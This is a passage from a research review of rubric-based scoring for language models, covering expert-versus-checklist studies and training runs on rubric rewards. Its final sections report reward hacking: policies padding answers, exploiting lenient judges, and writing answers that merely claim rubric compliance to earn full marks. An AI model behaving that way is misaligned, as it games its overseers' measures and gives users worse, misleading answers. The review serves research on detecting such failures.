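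In another comparison, the researchers added similar amounts of material to answers, either appending it or working it into the text. In medicine the additive score rose by 41.4 points for appended material and 40.3 for integrated material, and in science by 19.5 and 18.4. Integration did better by 4 to 12 points in writing and dialogue, but the integrated versions were also longer, by roughly the same proportion. The comparison covers only 35 to 108 answers per field, but it gives no sign that additive scoring rewards putting information where a reader would want it.

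### Asking for longer answers

A simpler way to test the effect of length than adding material by hand is to ask the same model for a longer answer. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, using physician-written rubrics in Chinese. An answer's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets, but any listed safety-critical error sets the score to zero. They prompted DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max for concise but complete, plain, and detailed interpretations of 284 short clinical scenarios and 122 real laboratory reports.

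The median answer grew from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 820 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max. Scores rose with length in all four combinations of model and task. The table gives the rise per 1,000 characters, in points out of 100, with 95 per cent intervals.

| Model | Clinical scenarios | Laboratory reports |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.9 (5.6 to 10.4) | 5.2 (3.3 to 7.1) |
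| Qwen3.8-Max | 4.2 (2.4 to 6.0) | 5.7 (3.3 to 8.3) |

At those rates, changing the request from concise to detailed adds roughly 7 to 11 points. The ten models in the full benchmark scored between 29 and 66 on the clinical scenarios, so changing one phrase in the prompt could move a model several places in the ranking.

Zhao and colleagues used the average slope, 5.8 points per 1,000 characters, to recalculate all ten models' scores as if their answers were similar in length. The order on laboratory reports did not change. On the clinical scenarios, Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, which wrote the longest answers, dropped from second to fourth, and Kimi-K3 rose from fourth to second. Baichuan-M4 stayed first by a wide margin. The adjustment is rough because it applies a slope measured on two models to all ten. The slope also combines the effects of length and content, since a model asked for detail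 adds information as well as words.

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, found no such advantage for length. Two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers against the official scoring standards. Within a question, longer answers scored higher, with a median rank correlation between length and score of 0.60 to 0.74 for every judge. This pattern did not hold across writers. Sonnet's answers averaged about 520 characters and Luna's about 230, yet their mean scores were 87.5 and 86.8 out of 100. Luna's scores rose from 79.0 at low effort to 93.4 at high effort, while the length of its answers hardly changed.

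Lin explains this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern within groups disappears or reverses in the combined data. In an invented example, a terse writer needs 50 characters to cover a criterion and a wordy writer needs 115. Each writes three answers to a question, covering one, two and four criteria. The terse answers are 50, 100 and 200 characters long, and the wordy ones are 115, 230 and 460. Across the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72, because covering more criteria takes more characters. But both writers have the same average score, although the wordy one uses 2.3 times as many characters.

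Zhao and colleagues' result is consistent with this. They asked the same model to write more, and the longer answers covered more. Across their ten models, average length and average score are only weakly related, with a rank correlation of about 0.19, calculated from their published figures for all the open-ended tasks. In both studies, scores rise with coverage, and a given writer covers more by writing more. A policy in training is more like the model in Zhao and colleagues' experiment than Lin's pair of writers, because training compares several answers by the same model to the same prompt.

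How much a model can gain by saying more also depends on the rubric. Lin's exam questions state what an answer should cover, and no rubric has more than four criteria, so a good answer soon has no more points to earn. Zhao and colleagues' rubrics include items that the prompt doesn't ask for, such as naming the guideline behind a conclusion, so a longer answer is more likely to earn credit for them.

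The type of criterion matters as well. Mahmoud and colleagues separated presence criteria, which require an answer to include something, from absence criteria, which require it to leave something out. In 4,000 answers saved from different stages of a training run, longer answers to the same prompt tended to meet more presence criteria, but length had essentially no relation to how many absence criteria they met. They don't claim that either causes the other. *ResearchRubrics* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents that write research reports, also found that longer reports met more criteria, and attributes this partly to the reports containing more real information. Average report length ranged from about 1,800 words for Perplexity's agent to more than 7,500 for Google's.

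### Changing the arithmetic

Qian and colleagues kept the answers and the judge's verdicts fixed and changed only how the verdicts were combined. One rule was a flat weighted sum, and another was hierarchical, scoring groups of related criteria first and then combining the group scores. They also tried each structure with a second weighting scheme, and counted how often each rule gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred.

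| Rule | Accuracy, DeepSeek judge | Accuracy, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| Hierarchical | 72.6% | 71.3% |
| Flat, second weighting scheme | 72.2% | 73.3% |
| Hierarchical, second weighting scheme | 72.5% | 71.3% |

The differences are small, and the plain sum is either the best rule or within 0.3 percentage points of it. Qian and colleagues conclude that the design of the criteria matters more than how their scores are combined, which agrees with Dawes's finding that crude weights predict well. But all four rules are weighted averages, so each lets easy points make up for a missed decision. The experiment includes no rule that prevents this.

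Weights do seem to help when they are fitted to people's preferences. *EcomWriteBench* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) scored e-commerce texts from 0 to 10 on up to 37 abilities and fitted the weights to the preferences of retail practitioners. With weights fitted to each task, the weighted sum agreed with the practitioners on 89 per cent of pairs from new queries. A sum with equal weights agreed less often, and conventional scoring by a language-model judge agreed on 79 per cent. These figures cover only pairs on which the practitioners were unanimous, which makes high agreement easier to reach.

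Changing how much a single failed check counts has a much larger effect. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) graded security reports with checklists written by a language model. When a report had to pass every check, only 5.6 per cent of the correct reports passed. Allowing one failed check raised this to 69.4 per cent, without changing the verdict on any check. The looser rule may also pass more flawed reports, and cannot pass fewer. Most of the checks that failed correct reports were for content outside the task, such as advice on fixing the problem.

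Small errors also compound when an answer must pass every check. If each of ten checks wrongly fails 5 per cent of correct answers, independently of the others, only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, of correct answers pass all ten. In a set of responses that human annotators had judged faithful to their sources, 41 per cent passed all ten checks when each was applied separately. A judge given the same ten checks as one paragraph and asked for a single verdict passed 75 per cent.

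Asgari and colleagues therefore give an argument for summing. In a rubric with thirty equal criteria, one mistaken verdict or misguided criterion lowers an answer's score by about three points out of 100, while under an all-or-nothing rule it can reduce the score to zero. Summing protects a good answer from the rubric's mistakes through the same property that lets a policy make up for a missed decision.

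### From an incentive to a trained model

These tests are cheap and can show which changes a score rewards in the answers a model gives now. If deleting the key advice barely changes the score, a developer knows before paying for training that the score will do little to keep that advice in the model's answers.

What a policy learns also depends on what it already writes, whereas researchers can insert anything they like into a fixed answer. An edit worth 7.3 points has no effect on training if the policy never produces anything similar. The credit for each edit also changes as the policy changes, so a test on the untrained model's answers cannot show which change will earn the most points next. A list of six edits also cannot include a trick that nobody has thought of.

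Qian and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules is similarly limited because it measures accuracy on existing answers. A flaw that affects only rare answers barely changes the accuracy figures, even if training would later make those answers common. Two rules that differ by half a percentage point on existing pairs could therefore lead to very different policies or nearly identical ones.

The edit experiment shows that credit on fixed answers is an uncertain guide to the effects of training. Naming earned nothing in either science or writing, while added substance earned more in writing than in science and reduced economy more. Based on these figures, training on the sum should have harmed writing at least as much as science. Instead, the same researchers' training runs made answers more appropriate in writing and less appropriate in science, and the researchers did not establish why.

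## Do experts prefer the answers that score highest?

Medical schools compared checklist scores with expert opinion decades before anyone trained a language model on a rubric. In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), candidates move through a series of timed stations, where they might question an actor who plays a patient or stitch a simulated wound. The examiner at each station either ticks off a checklist of questions and steps or gives a global rating, an expert's judgment of how good the performance was. The checklist is a form of additive scoring, while a global rating from an examiner with no checklist is close to rubric-free judgment, although some global scales have separate marks for a few broad qualities.

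### Candidates examined by checklist

Critics of clinical checklists usually complain that they reward thoroughness instead of competence. *Skill Proficiency is Predicted by Intubation Frequency of Emergency Medicine Attending Physicians* gives the example of a novice who performs every step poorly but gets the same ticks as an expert.

Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996), in *The risks of thoroughness*, compared detailed checklists with global ratings in an eight-station OSCE taken by 96 medical students. Examiners scored 39 students with checklists and gave the other 57 a single global rating per station. The global ratings were as consistent as the checklists, both between examiners and from station to station, and both kinds of score correlated to a similar degree with a multiple-choice test. The checklists therefore didn't mislead anyone, but they didn't improve reliability either.

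Regehr and colleagues (1998) did find a difference when 53 surgery residents, doctors with one to six years of specialist training, operated on bench models at eight stations while two surgeons watched. One surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, and the other gave only a global rating. Checklist scores explained 58 per cent of the variation in the residents' level of training. Adding the same surgeon's global rating raised this to 71 per cent, so the surgeons had evidently noticed something the checklist left out. Filling in the checklist first did not make the global rating any more accurate.

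Two other studies had similar results. In *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents*, global ratings separated about 20 residents by level of training, but checklists did not. *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that the checklist scores of 144 residents correlated only 0.19 with their global ratings. The global ratings correlated modestly with a separate knowledge test (0.27), while the checklist scores' correlation with it (0.14) was too small to distinguish from zero.

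In the best-known study, *OSCE Checklists Do Not Capture Increasing Levels of Expertise* (1999), Brian Hodges and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 family-medicine residents and 14 experienced family doctors interview actors at two psychiatry stations. The experienced doctors received the highest global ratings but the lowest checklist scores. A plausible reason is that experts recognize a pattern early and stop asking questions that a student still needs to ask. If this result held generally, choosing doctors by checklist score would favor the less expert ones.

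Later evidence suggests that this pattern doesn't hold generally. Wood and Pugh analyzed 27 stations from three rounds of an examination for internal-medicine residents in their first to fourth years. Global ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and the two rose equally at 13. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, a study of 45 physicians performing heart scans, both methods separated levels of expertise, and the checklist was more reliable. That checklist used a five-point scale for each item instead of a yes or no, which may be why it did so well.

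A systematic review of simulation-based examinations, covering 45 studies up to early 2013, found an average correlation of 0.76 between checklist scores and global ratings. Examiners agreed about equally well under both methods (0.81 for checklists and 0.78 for global ratings). Global ratings were more consistent across stations (0.80 versus 0.69), but the two methods usually had similar relationships with other measures of skill.

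Adding up ticks usually ranks human candidates roughly as an expert would, much as Dawes's crude sums did for graduate students. A student may guess what is on the checklist but, unlike a policy, doesn't make 150,000 attempts and get a score after each one.

Some of the trouble with checklists comes from the choice of items. *Clinically Discriminating Checklists Versus Thoroughness Checklists* (Yudkowsky, Park and colleagues, 2014) started with checklists of about 20 items for each of six cases. Four clinicians picked out the items that help a doctor decide between competing diagnoses, and the researchers compared 155 final-year medical students' scores on the full and shortened lists. Internal consistency rose from 0.80 to 0.92 with the shortened lists, even though shorter tests are normally less reliable because chance errors average out over fewer items. The remaining items were also better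 at telling strong students from weak ones. The estimate of how well scores would generalize improved much less, from 0.504 to 0.533. Yudkowsky and colleagues conclude that items a student can perform without thinking add noise to the score. RubricHub's final stage, by contrast, only adds criteria.

### Criteria compliance in education

Education researchers have had a similar argument about essays. In *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009), Royce Sadler described two anomalies that experienced markers encounter. A marker may think a piece of work is brilliant although it isn't outstanding on each criterion, or mediocre although it does well on all of them. A marker may also find a strength or fault that matters a great deal but isn't among the criteria. Sadler concluded that breaking a judgment into preset parts can distort the grade, however carefully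 someone chooses the parts. In measurement theory terms, his markers were seeing both a failure of addition and the effect of omitted attributes.

Harry Torrance was more concerned with how criteria affect students. His *Assessment as Learning?* (2007) looked at colleges and workplace training in England, where tutors explained the criteria and coached students to meet them. This raised achievement as the institutions measured it, but Torrance warned that "criteria compliance" was coming to replace learning, which is a close human counterpart to reward hacking.

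In *A Critical Review of the Arguments against the Use of Rubrics* (2020), Ernesto Panadero and Anders Jonsson found that many of the objections had little empirical support, and that several were about poor use of rubrics more than rubrics themselves. In *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, Nagl reports that rubrics raise agreement between human markers, especially when the rubric is specific to the task and the markers get examples or training. Rubrics also improve students' work when teachers use them for feedback. In a German mock examination in public law, Strecker and colleagues found that different markers' grades for the same script spread over an average of 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a grading scheme, and 2.94 with one.

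These benefits depend partly on the teacher, who can see when an essay satisfies the rubric's wording but misses the point, and can then depart from the rubric. An automatic weighted sum removes this discretion, so Sadler's and Torrance's objections may apply more strongly to training a language model than to a well-run classroom.

### Practising lawyers and thirty legal tasks

For language models, the most direct comparison of rubrics with expert preference comes from law. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 30 tasks from a collection by the legal AI company Harvey, such as finding the provisions in a services agreement that a change of control would trigger. They then prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in six respects at once, including analytical depth, completeness and willingness to take a position.

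The judges were 51 lawyers with 3 to 35 years of experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer from each level and either scored all three against Harvey's expert-written rubric or compared them in pairs. This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons. The median time was 4.7 minutes for a rubric score and 1.9 minutes for a comparison.

For each task, the researchers combined the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three levels and measured its correlation with the intended order. The average correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship, was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubric scores.

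The gap between individual judgments is much smaller. In a single comparison, lawyers favored the answer from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Pooling explains the difference. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and if each has a 66.9 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. Pooling rubric scores helps only if the rubric itself favors the better answer, because adding lawyers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a wrong ranking.

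Harvey's rubrics also subtract points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. To find out whether these deductions were to blame, the researchers removed them and ranked the levels again. The table shows the share of the 30 tasks in which each method put two levels in the intended order.

| Judge and method | Good above intermediate | Excellent above good | Excellent above intermediate |
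|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers, comparisons | 93% | 83% | 97% |
| Lawyers, rubric | 60% | 53% | 57% |
| Lawyers, rubric without deductions | 63% | 53% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4, comparisons | 87% | 57% | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric | 50% | 23% | 37% |
| GPT-5.4, rubric without deductions | 73% | 57% | 83% |

Removing the deductions made little difference to the lawyers' rankings and a large difference to those of GPT-5.4. As the intended quality rose, the model awarded slightly more positive points (9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 on average) but also took more away (1.9, 2.3 and 3.0). The net scores were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3, so the excellent answers came last. Without deductions, the model's rubric scores recovered the order about as often as its comparisons did, 71 per cent of the time on average. (Penalty items behave differently again in training, which a later section covers.)

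The lawyers' rubric scores failed for another reason. Most criteria did not separate the levels of answer. When Yang and colleagues compared answers from different levels on one criterion at a time, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent answers got more points than intermediate ones in 14.1 per cent of these comparisons and fewer in 10.5 per cent, so the differences nearly cancelled out.

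This is a serious failure, but it isn't box-ticking. The excellent answers were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, so a rubric that rewarded superficial coverage should have strongly favored them. These rubrics barely did. When the lawyers gave their overall preferences, they tended to choose the longer answers.

### How much of the preference was length?

In the original comparisons, the higher-level answer was longer 99.3 per cent of the time. The researchers therefore ran a follow-up in which 12 of the lawyers returned to pairs they had already judged. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the lower-level answer to be longer than the excellent one by about as much as it had been shorter. Across 300 comparisons, the share of judgments favoring the excellent answer fell from 70.3 to 43.7 per cent.

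A simple model separates the effect of length from that of the excellent answer's other advantages. Suppose that being longer adds *L* to the excellent answer's chance of winning and being shorter subtracts the same amount, while its other advantages add *Q*. Then 0.5 + *Q* + *L* = 0.703 and 0.5 + *Q* − *L* = 0.437, so *L* is 13.3 percentage points and *Q* is 7.0. Length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. With length balanced, the excellent answer would win 57.0 per cent of the time, not far above the 54.2 per cent for rubric scores in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the follow-up covered only some of the pairs, and the uncertainty range for *Q* is about 1 to 13 points.

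None of this proves that the lawyers were biased, because a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis, and the rewritten answers may have improved as they got longer. In the main experiment, the size of the length gap had no clear effect on the win rate, which was 64 per cent for the smallest gaps and 66 per cent for the largest.

Nagl raises two objections to the design. First, the quality levels were created by prompting, which raised or lowered every dimension of quality together. Real answers tend to be good on some issues and poor on others, and rubrics are meant to detect that kind of difference. Second, nobody had checked Harvey's rubrics against graded answers. The result may therefore show only that these rubrics are poor at detecting this artificial difference, not that rubrics in general are poor at detecting quality.

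*JudgmentBench* partly answers the objection about prompting. In a further test, the researchers generated answers that were strong in some respects and weaker in others, and had GPT-5.4 judge 1,500 pairs. Comparisons favored the answer that was better on average 58 per cent of the time, and rubric scores did so 45 per cent of the time. The gap between the two methods remained, but no lawyer took part, and the answers' mixed qualities still came from a prompt.

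The results by experience are another reason for caution. Lawyers with four to seven years of practice picked the higher-level answer in 74.3 per cent of comparisons. Those with twenty years or more did so in only 55.7 per cent, and their rubric scores were right 50.6 per cent of the time, no better than chance. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this could be an accident. But if the prompt had created real differences in quality, the most experienced lawyers would probably have noticed them at least as often as their juniors. The senior lawyers may have been less impressed by long answers.

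### Rubrics that bring judges closer to experts

Evidence from research questions favors rubrics. *ResearchQA* (Yifei, Chang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract 21,400 questions from survey articles in 75 fields, along with a rubric of about eight items for each. A typical item is whether the answer compares reaction rates before and after a catalyst becomes saturated. Thirty-one annotators, nearly all doctoral students, chose between paired answers to questions in their own fields.

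When GPT-4.1-mini chose the better answer without the rubric, it agreed with the annotators 71 per cent of the time. Taking rubric coverage into account raised this to 74 per cent. The annotators agreed with each other 84 per cent of the time, so the rubric closed about a quarter of the gap.

To compute the combined score, the model compares the two answers twice, once in each order, and gives the preferred answer 4 points each time. It then rates how fully each answer covers each rubric item, from 0 to 4, and adds these ratings to that answer's total. An answer that wins both comparisons starts 8 points ahead, so its rival must completely cover more than two additional items to overtake it. If each answer wins one comparison, the coverage ratings determine which scores higher.

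The total still includes the overall verdict, so the result supports using coverage alongside an expert-like preference but not in place of it. It makes sense that rubrics would help here, because a small general model may not know what a specialist expects from an answer about catalysts, and a rubric drawn from a survey article can supply that knowledge. Harvey's rubrics may have added less to what a practising lawyer already knew.

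*ResearchQA* also suggests that coverage is easy to overrate. GPT-4.1-mini judged 26.0 per cent of items to be completely covered, while the annotators judged only 12.3 per cent to be. In about 70 per cent of cases, the annotators thought that omitting an item would make the answer worse, so answers can earn credit for a substantial minority of items that a specialist wouldn't miss. When the researchers removed a 250-word guideline, answers from Perplexity's deep-research system grew from 267 to 1,431 words on average, and coverage rose from 76 to 85 per cent. Expert-written answers on similar topics average 289 words.

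Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, tested how well different rubrics predict which of two research reports people prefer. Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree judged 5,651 pairs, with three or more experts per pair, and a majority vote decided which report counted as preferred. The researchers had already discarded the obviously bad reports, so the reports in each pair were hard to rank. To score a report, a judge rated it from 1 to 10 on each criterion and took the weighted average. This method still adds up scores across criteria, but each score reflects how well the report meets the criterion.

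Scoring with the same general criteria for every question identified the preferred report 48.8 per cent of the time, slightly worse than tossing a coin. The table gives the accuracy of methods that use a language model.

| Model | Overall verdict on the pair | Rubric written on request | Rubric writer trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 59.9% | 60.8% | |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.2% | 59.2% | |
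| Qwen3-14B | 53.7% | 56.1% | 65.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.5% | 58.5% | 65.7% |

Rubrics tailored to the question did better than an overall verdict with every model, but the differences of one or two points could be chance, since the test set had only about 565 pairs. Training made a larger difference. After Lv and colleagues rewarded two smaller models for writing rubrics that ranked the experts' preferred report higher, both outperformed GPT-5. An additive score can evidently match expert preferences better than an overall verdict from a much stronger model, if the criteria have been fitted to them.

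Cope and colleagues, whose study Nagl reviews, had GPT-5 grade 205 student answers from four American law-school finals. Its grades correlated between 0.78 and 0.93 with the professors' grades when it had the professor's rubric, and between 0.66 and 0.80 when it was simply asked for a grade. Scoring each element of the rubric separately did no better than giving one overall grade with the rubric in view. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the information in the rubric, and that summing separate scores contributed nothing.

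Rubric scores can still differ sharply from experts' scores when one error matters more than everything else. Nagl also describes an experiment by Karp and colleagues with the entrance examination for Poland's public-procurement appeals board. Language models wrote three draft judgments, and another model graded them using the examiners' criteria and the correct legal analysis. It gave them 85 to 90 points out of 100. The human committee gave them between 8 and 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. The grading model may have missed the errors, or it may have detected them but given enough credit elsewhere to outweigh them. Three drafts are too few to show how common this is, but a gap of at least 48 points is far larger than ordinary disagreement between markers.

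### How closely can a score match expert preference?

No score can match experts perfectly when the experts disagree. In the study by Lv and colleagues, two experts chose the same report from a pair 71.4 per cent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 per cent of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit for any scoring method trained on these preferences. By that standard, their best rubrics, at 65.7 per cent, have little room to improve.

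How firm the limit is depends on where the disagreement comes from. Suppose experts agree completely on 43 per cent of the pairs and choose at random on the rest. Two experts would then agree about 71 per cent of the time, and even a perfect scoring method would match the majority only that often, because the majority's choice on the other pairs is random too. Suppose instead that in each pair, about 83 per cent of experts would prefer the same report. Two experts would agree about as often as before, but always picking the more popular report would match the majority of three experts about 92 per cent of the time. The real pattern of disagreement is probably between these two cases, since agreement was higher on law and science than on the arts and daily life. A score of 65.7 per cent could therefore be close to the best possible or well short of it.

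The choice of expert standard also matters because a scoring method may agree poorly with one expert's grades but well with a panel's average, or the reverse. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The reliability of one professor's grades was 0.58, but that of the average of all 17 was 0.96. In another case, 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts from a German mock examination, using a model solution but no point scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were on average 6.47 points apart on the 18-point scale.

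Researchers can raise the agreement figures by leaving out the hard cases, as *EcomWriteBench* did. The gap between its 89 per cent and the 65.7 per cent for research reports therefore doesn't show that its rubric is better.

### Weaknesses of overall judgment

Expert preference is the natural standard for checking rubric scores, but it has faults that rubrics were supposed to correct. One is the halo effect, which itemized marking doesn't fully remove. Earlier studies cited in *JudgmentBench* found that a marker who likes an answer may become generous on each criterion. When that happens, thirty separate verdicts contain less independent information than they appear to. According to Nagl, markers also give higher grades to longer answers, legible handwriting and legal jargon, and they shift their grades towards one they have already seen.

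In *JudgmentBench*, a statistical model given only superficial features of the answers, such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings, partly predicted the lawyers' preferences. It scored 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini's preferences, so a small model used as a judge may be more influenced by appearance than a lawyer is.

Judges who favor longer answers would tend to prefer a box-ticking model that writes more. In some of the training runs in the next section, judges working without a rubric prefer the untrained model's shorter answers, so length bias is unlikely to explain their preference.

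The other weakness is that a preference comes without reasons. The lawyers' 1,530 comparisons did not show whether they were choosing better analysis or longer documents, and measuring the effect of length took a separate experiment. Nagl considers the lack of reasons a decisive objection in examinations, because German law entitles a candidate to the essential reasons for a grade. He also objects that a candidate's rank depends on who the other candidates are.

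Experts could also compare answers and record their reasons. In Cope and colleagues' study, a model that compared pairs of answers using the rubric matched the professors' grades about as well as one that graded each answer separately. Nagl suggests comparing each answer with fixed examples and giving a reason for every criterion, but found no study that had tried this.

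## What happens to answers when models are trained on the sum

Researchers study how training on a rubric score changes a policy's answers by saving copies of the policy at intervals and having judges not used in training grade each copy's answers. The most thorough study of this kind is by Mahmoud and colleagues, who separate the judge's errors from flaws in the rubric.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. In each field, they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and one with a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that costs substantially more to run. They compared both judges with a reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). On the model's answers before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 per cent of medical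 criteria and 76 per cent of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92 per cent in both fields.

### Credit for criteria the answers don't meet

Under the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both fields while the panel's score levelled off. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. On HealthBench, which uses physician-written criteria, the weak-judge policy's score rose from 0.214 before training to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained under the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

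To measure wrong credit directly, Mahmoud and colleagues compared saved versions of the policy 25 steps apart. They took the criteria that the training judge credited only in the later version and calculated how much of this new credit all three panel members rejected.

| Field | New credit rejected, weak judge | New credit rejected, strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
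| Science | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

These rates can be high even if the weak judge was right most of the time, because mistakes are concentrated among new credits. A judge that wavers over a criterion will sometimes credit it for the first time when the answer is no better. The rejected share also rises when real improvement runs out, even if the judge makes no more mistakes than before. The better evidence of exploitation is that the training score kept rising after the panel's score had stopped. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained under the same weak judge, showed the same pattern. They reached higher panel scores, but the rejected share again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 points.

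Because the panel is made of language models, Mahmoud and colleagues checked its members against about 3,200 pass-or-fail verdicts by human experts in each field. On a measure of agreement that counts passes and failures equally and has a maximum of 100, panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong judge 80, and the weak judge 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The weak judge was only slightly worse than the panel on this test, which used answers from older GPT-4 models that had not been trained to score well with any of these judges. A small weakness in a judge can matter much more after hundreds of training steps that reward a model for exploiting it.

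An independent study found the same divergence. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3-8B on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the same answers every 20 steps. On the harder part of HealthBench, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72 per cent. On research questions, the stronger judge's score dropped from about 67 per cent to 46. Both judges used the same criteria, so by the stronger judge's reckoning the later answers were not just padded but met fewer criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that a judge with a constant bias could not produce one falling curve and one rising curve, though they concede that a judge whose errors change with the policy could. (They also propose a remedy, which a later section covers.)

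Developers use weak judges because strong ones are expensive. The stronger model in that study cost twenty times as much per token, which is affordable for an occasional check but not for grading every answer at every step. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore looked for a warning sign that needs no outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same policy without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the policy learns to answer as if it had seen the criteria. In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The training judge's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so developers relying on the weak judge's score would not have known to stop earlier.

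### How judges come to give wrong credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits from the four runs. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the explanations from the training judge and the panel, then described in one sentence what the training judge had failed to enforce. The descriptions fell into three groups of similar size.

| Error | Share | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires two things and the answer has one |
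| Inferring unstated content | 34.6% | The answer makes a recommendation but omits the required reason |
| Accepting a loose match | 29.4% | The answer is on the right topic but doesn't make the required claim |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training. The judges made the first type of error despite being instructed to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it (except where the criterion only listed examples).

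This makes it harder to fix additive scoring with compound criteria, such as the one that required both the safe bicarbonate dose and its calculation. A judge that accepts the calculation alone would give full credit for both.

A judge may also give credit to an answer that only claims to have done the work. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning on RubricHub's science questions. In one, the model first learned to imitate answers that a larger model had written with the rubric in view. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a search for key phrases flagged 75.2 per cent of the small model's answers for claiming to be correct, well structured or compliant with the rubric. One answer, to a request for a derivation in statistical physics, described a derivation instead of giving it, and claimed to be at least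 7,000 words long and to meet the criteria. The judge gave it full marks. When Wang and colleagues told the same judge not to credit such claims and had it regrade the flagged answers, the small model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

In the other method, the larger model guided the small model's own attempts word by word. After the same reinforcement learning under the same judge, the search flagged only 1.7 per cent of answers, and regrading barely changed the average (0.894 to 0.889). The judge had the same weakness in both runs, but only one policy learned to exploit it. That policy had first imitated answers written to fit a rubric, which may have led it to produce claims about its own compliance that training could then reinforce.

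Biases in the judge can cause this kind of failure on their own. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a training environment in which researchers add known biases to the reward, reproduce the resulting hacking, and find the step where it begins.

### Better coverage, worse answers

Flaws in the rubric would remain even with a perfectly accurate judge. To study them, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the final version of the medical policy trained under the strong judge, using 500 questions. The same panel judged the answers with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 per cent when it did not.

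The rubric verdict was almost useless for predicting which answer the panel would prefer without the rubric. Both methods produced a clear majority on 432 questions. Judges without the rubric chose the untrained model on 304 of the 373 questions where the rubric favored the trained one (82 per cent), and on 51 of the 59 where the rubric favored the untrained one (86 per cent).

The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall, again without seeing the rubric. The last column gives the changes when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions. (They calculated the changes before rounding.)

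| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

These judges had no rubric, but they were instructed to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter one that is fully accurate. They also had to rate conciseness and relevance before giving an overall rating. These instructions may explain part of the reversal, and judges asked only which answer was better might have preferred the untrained model less often.

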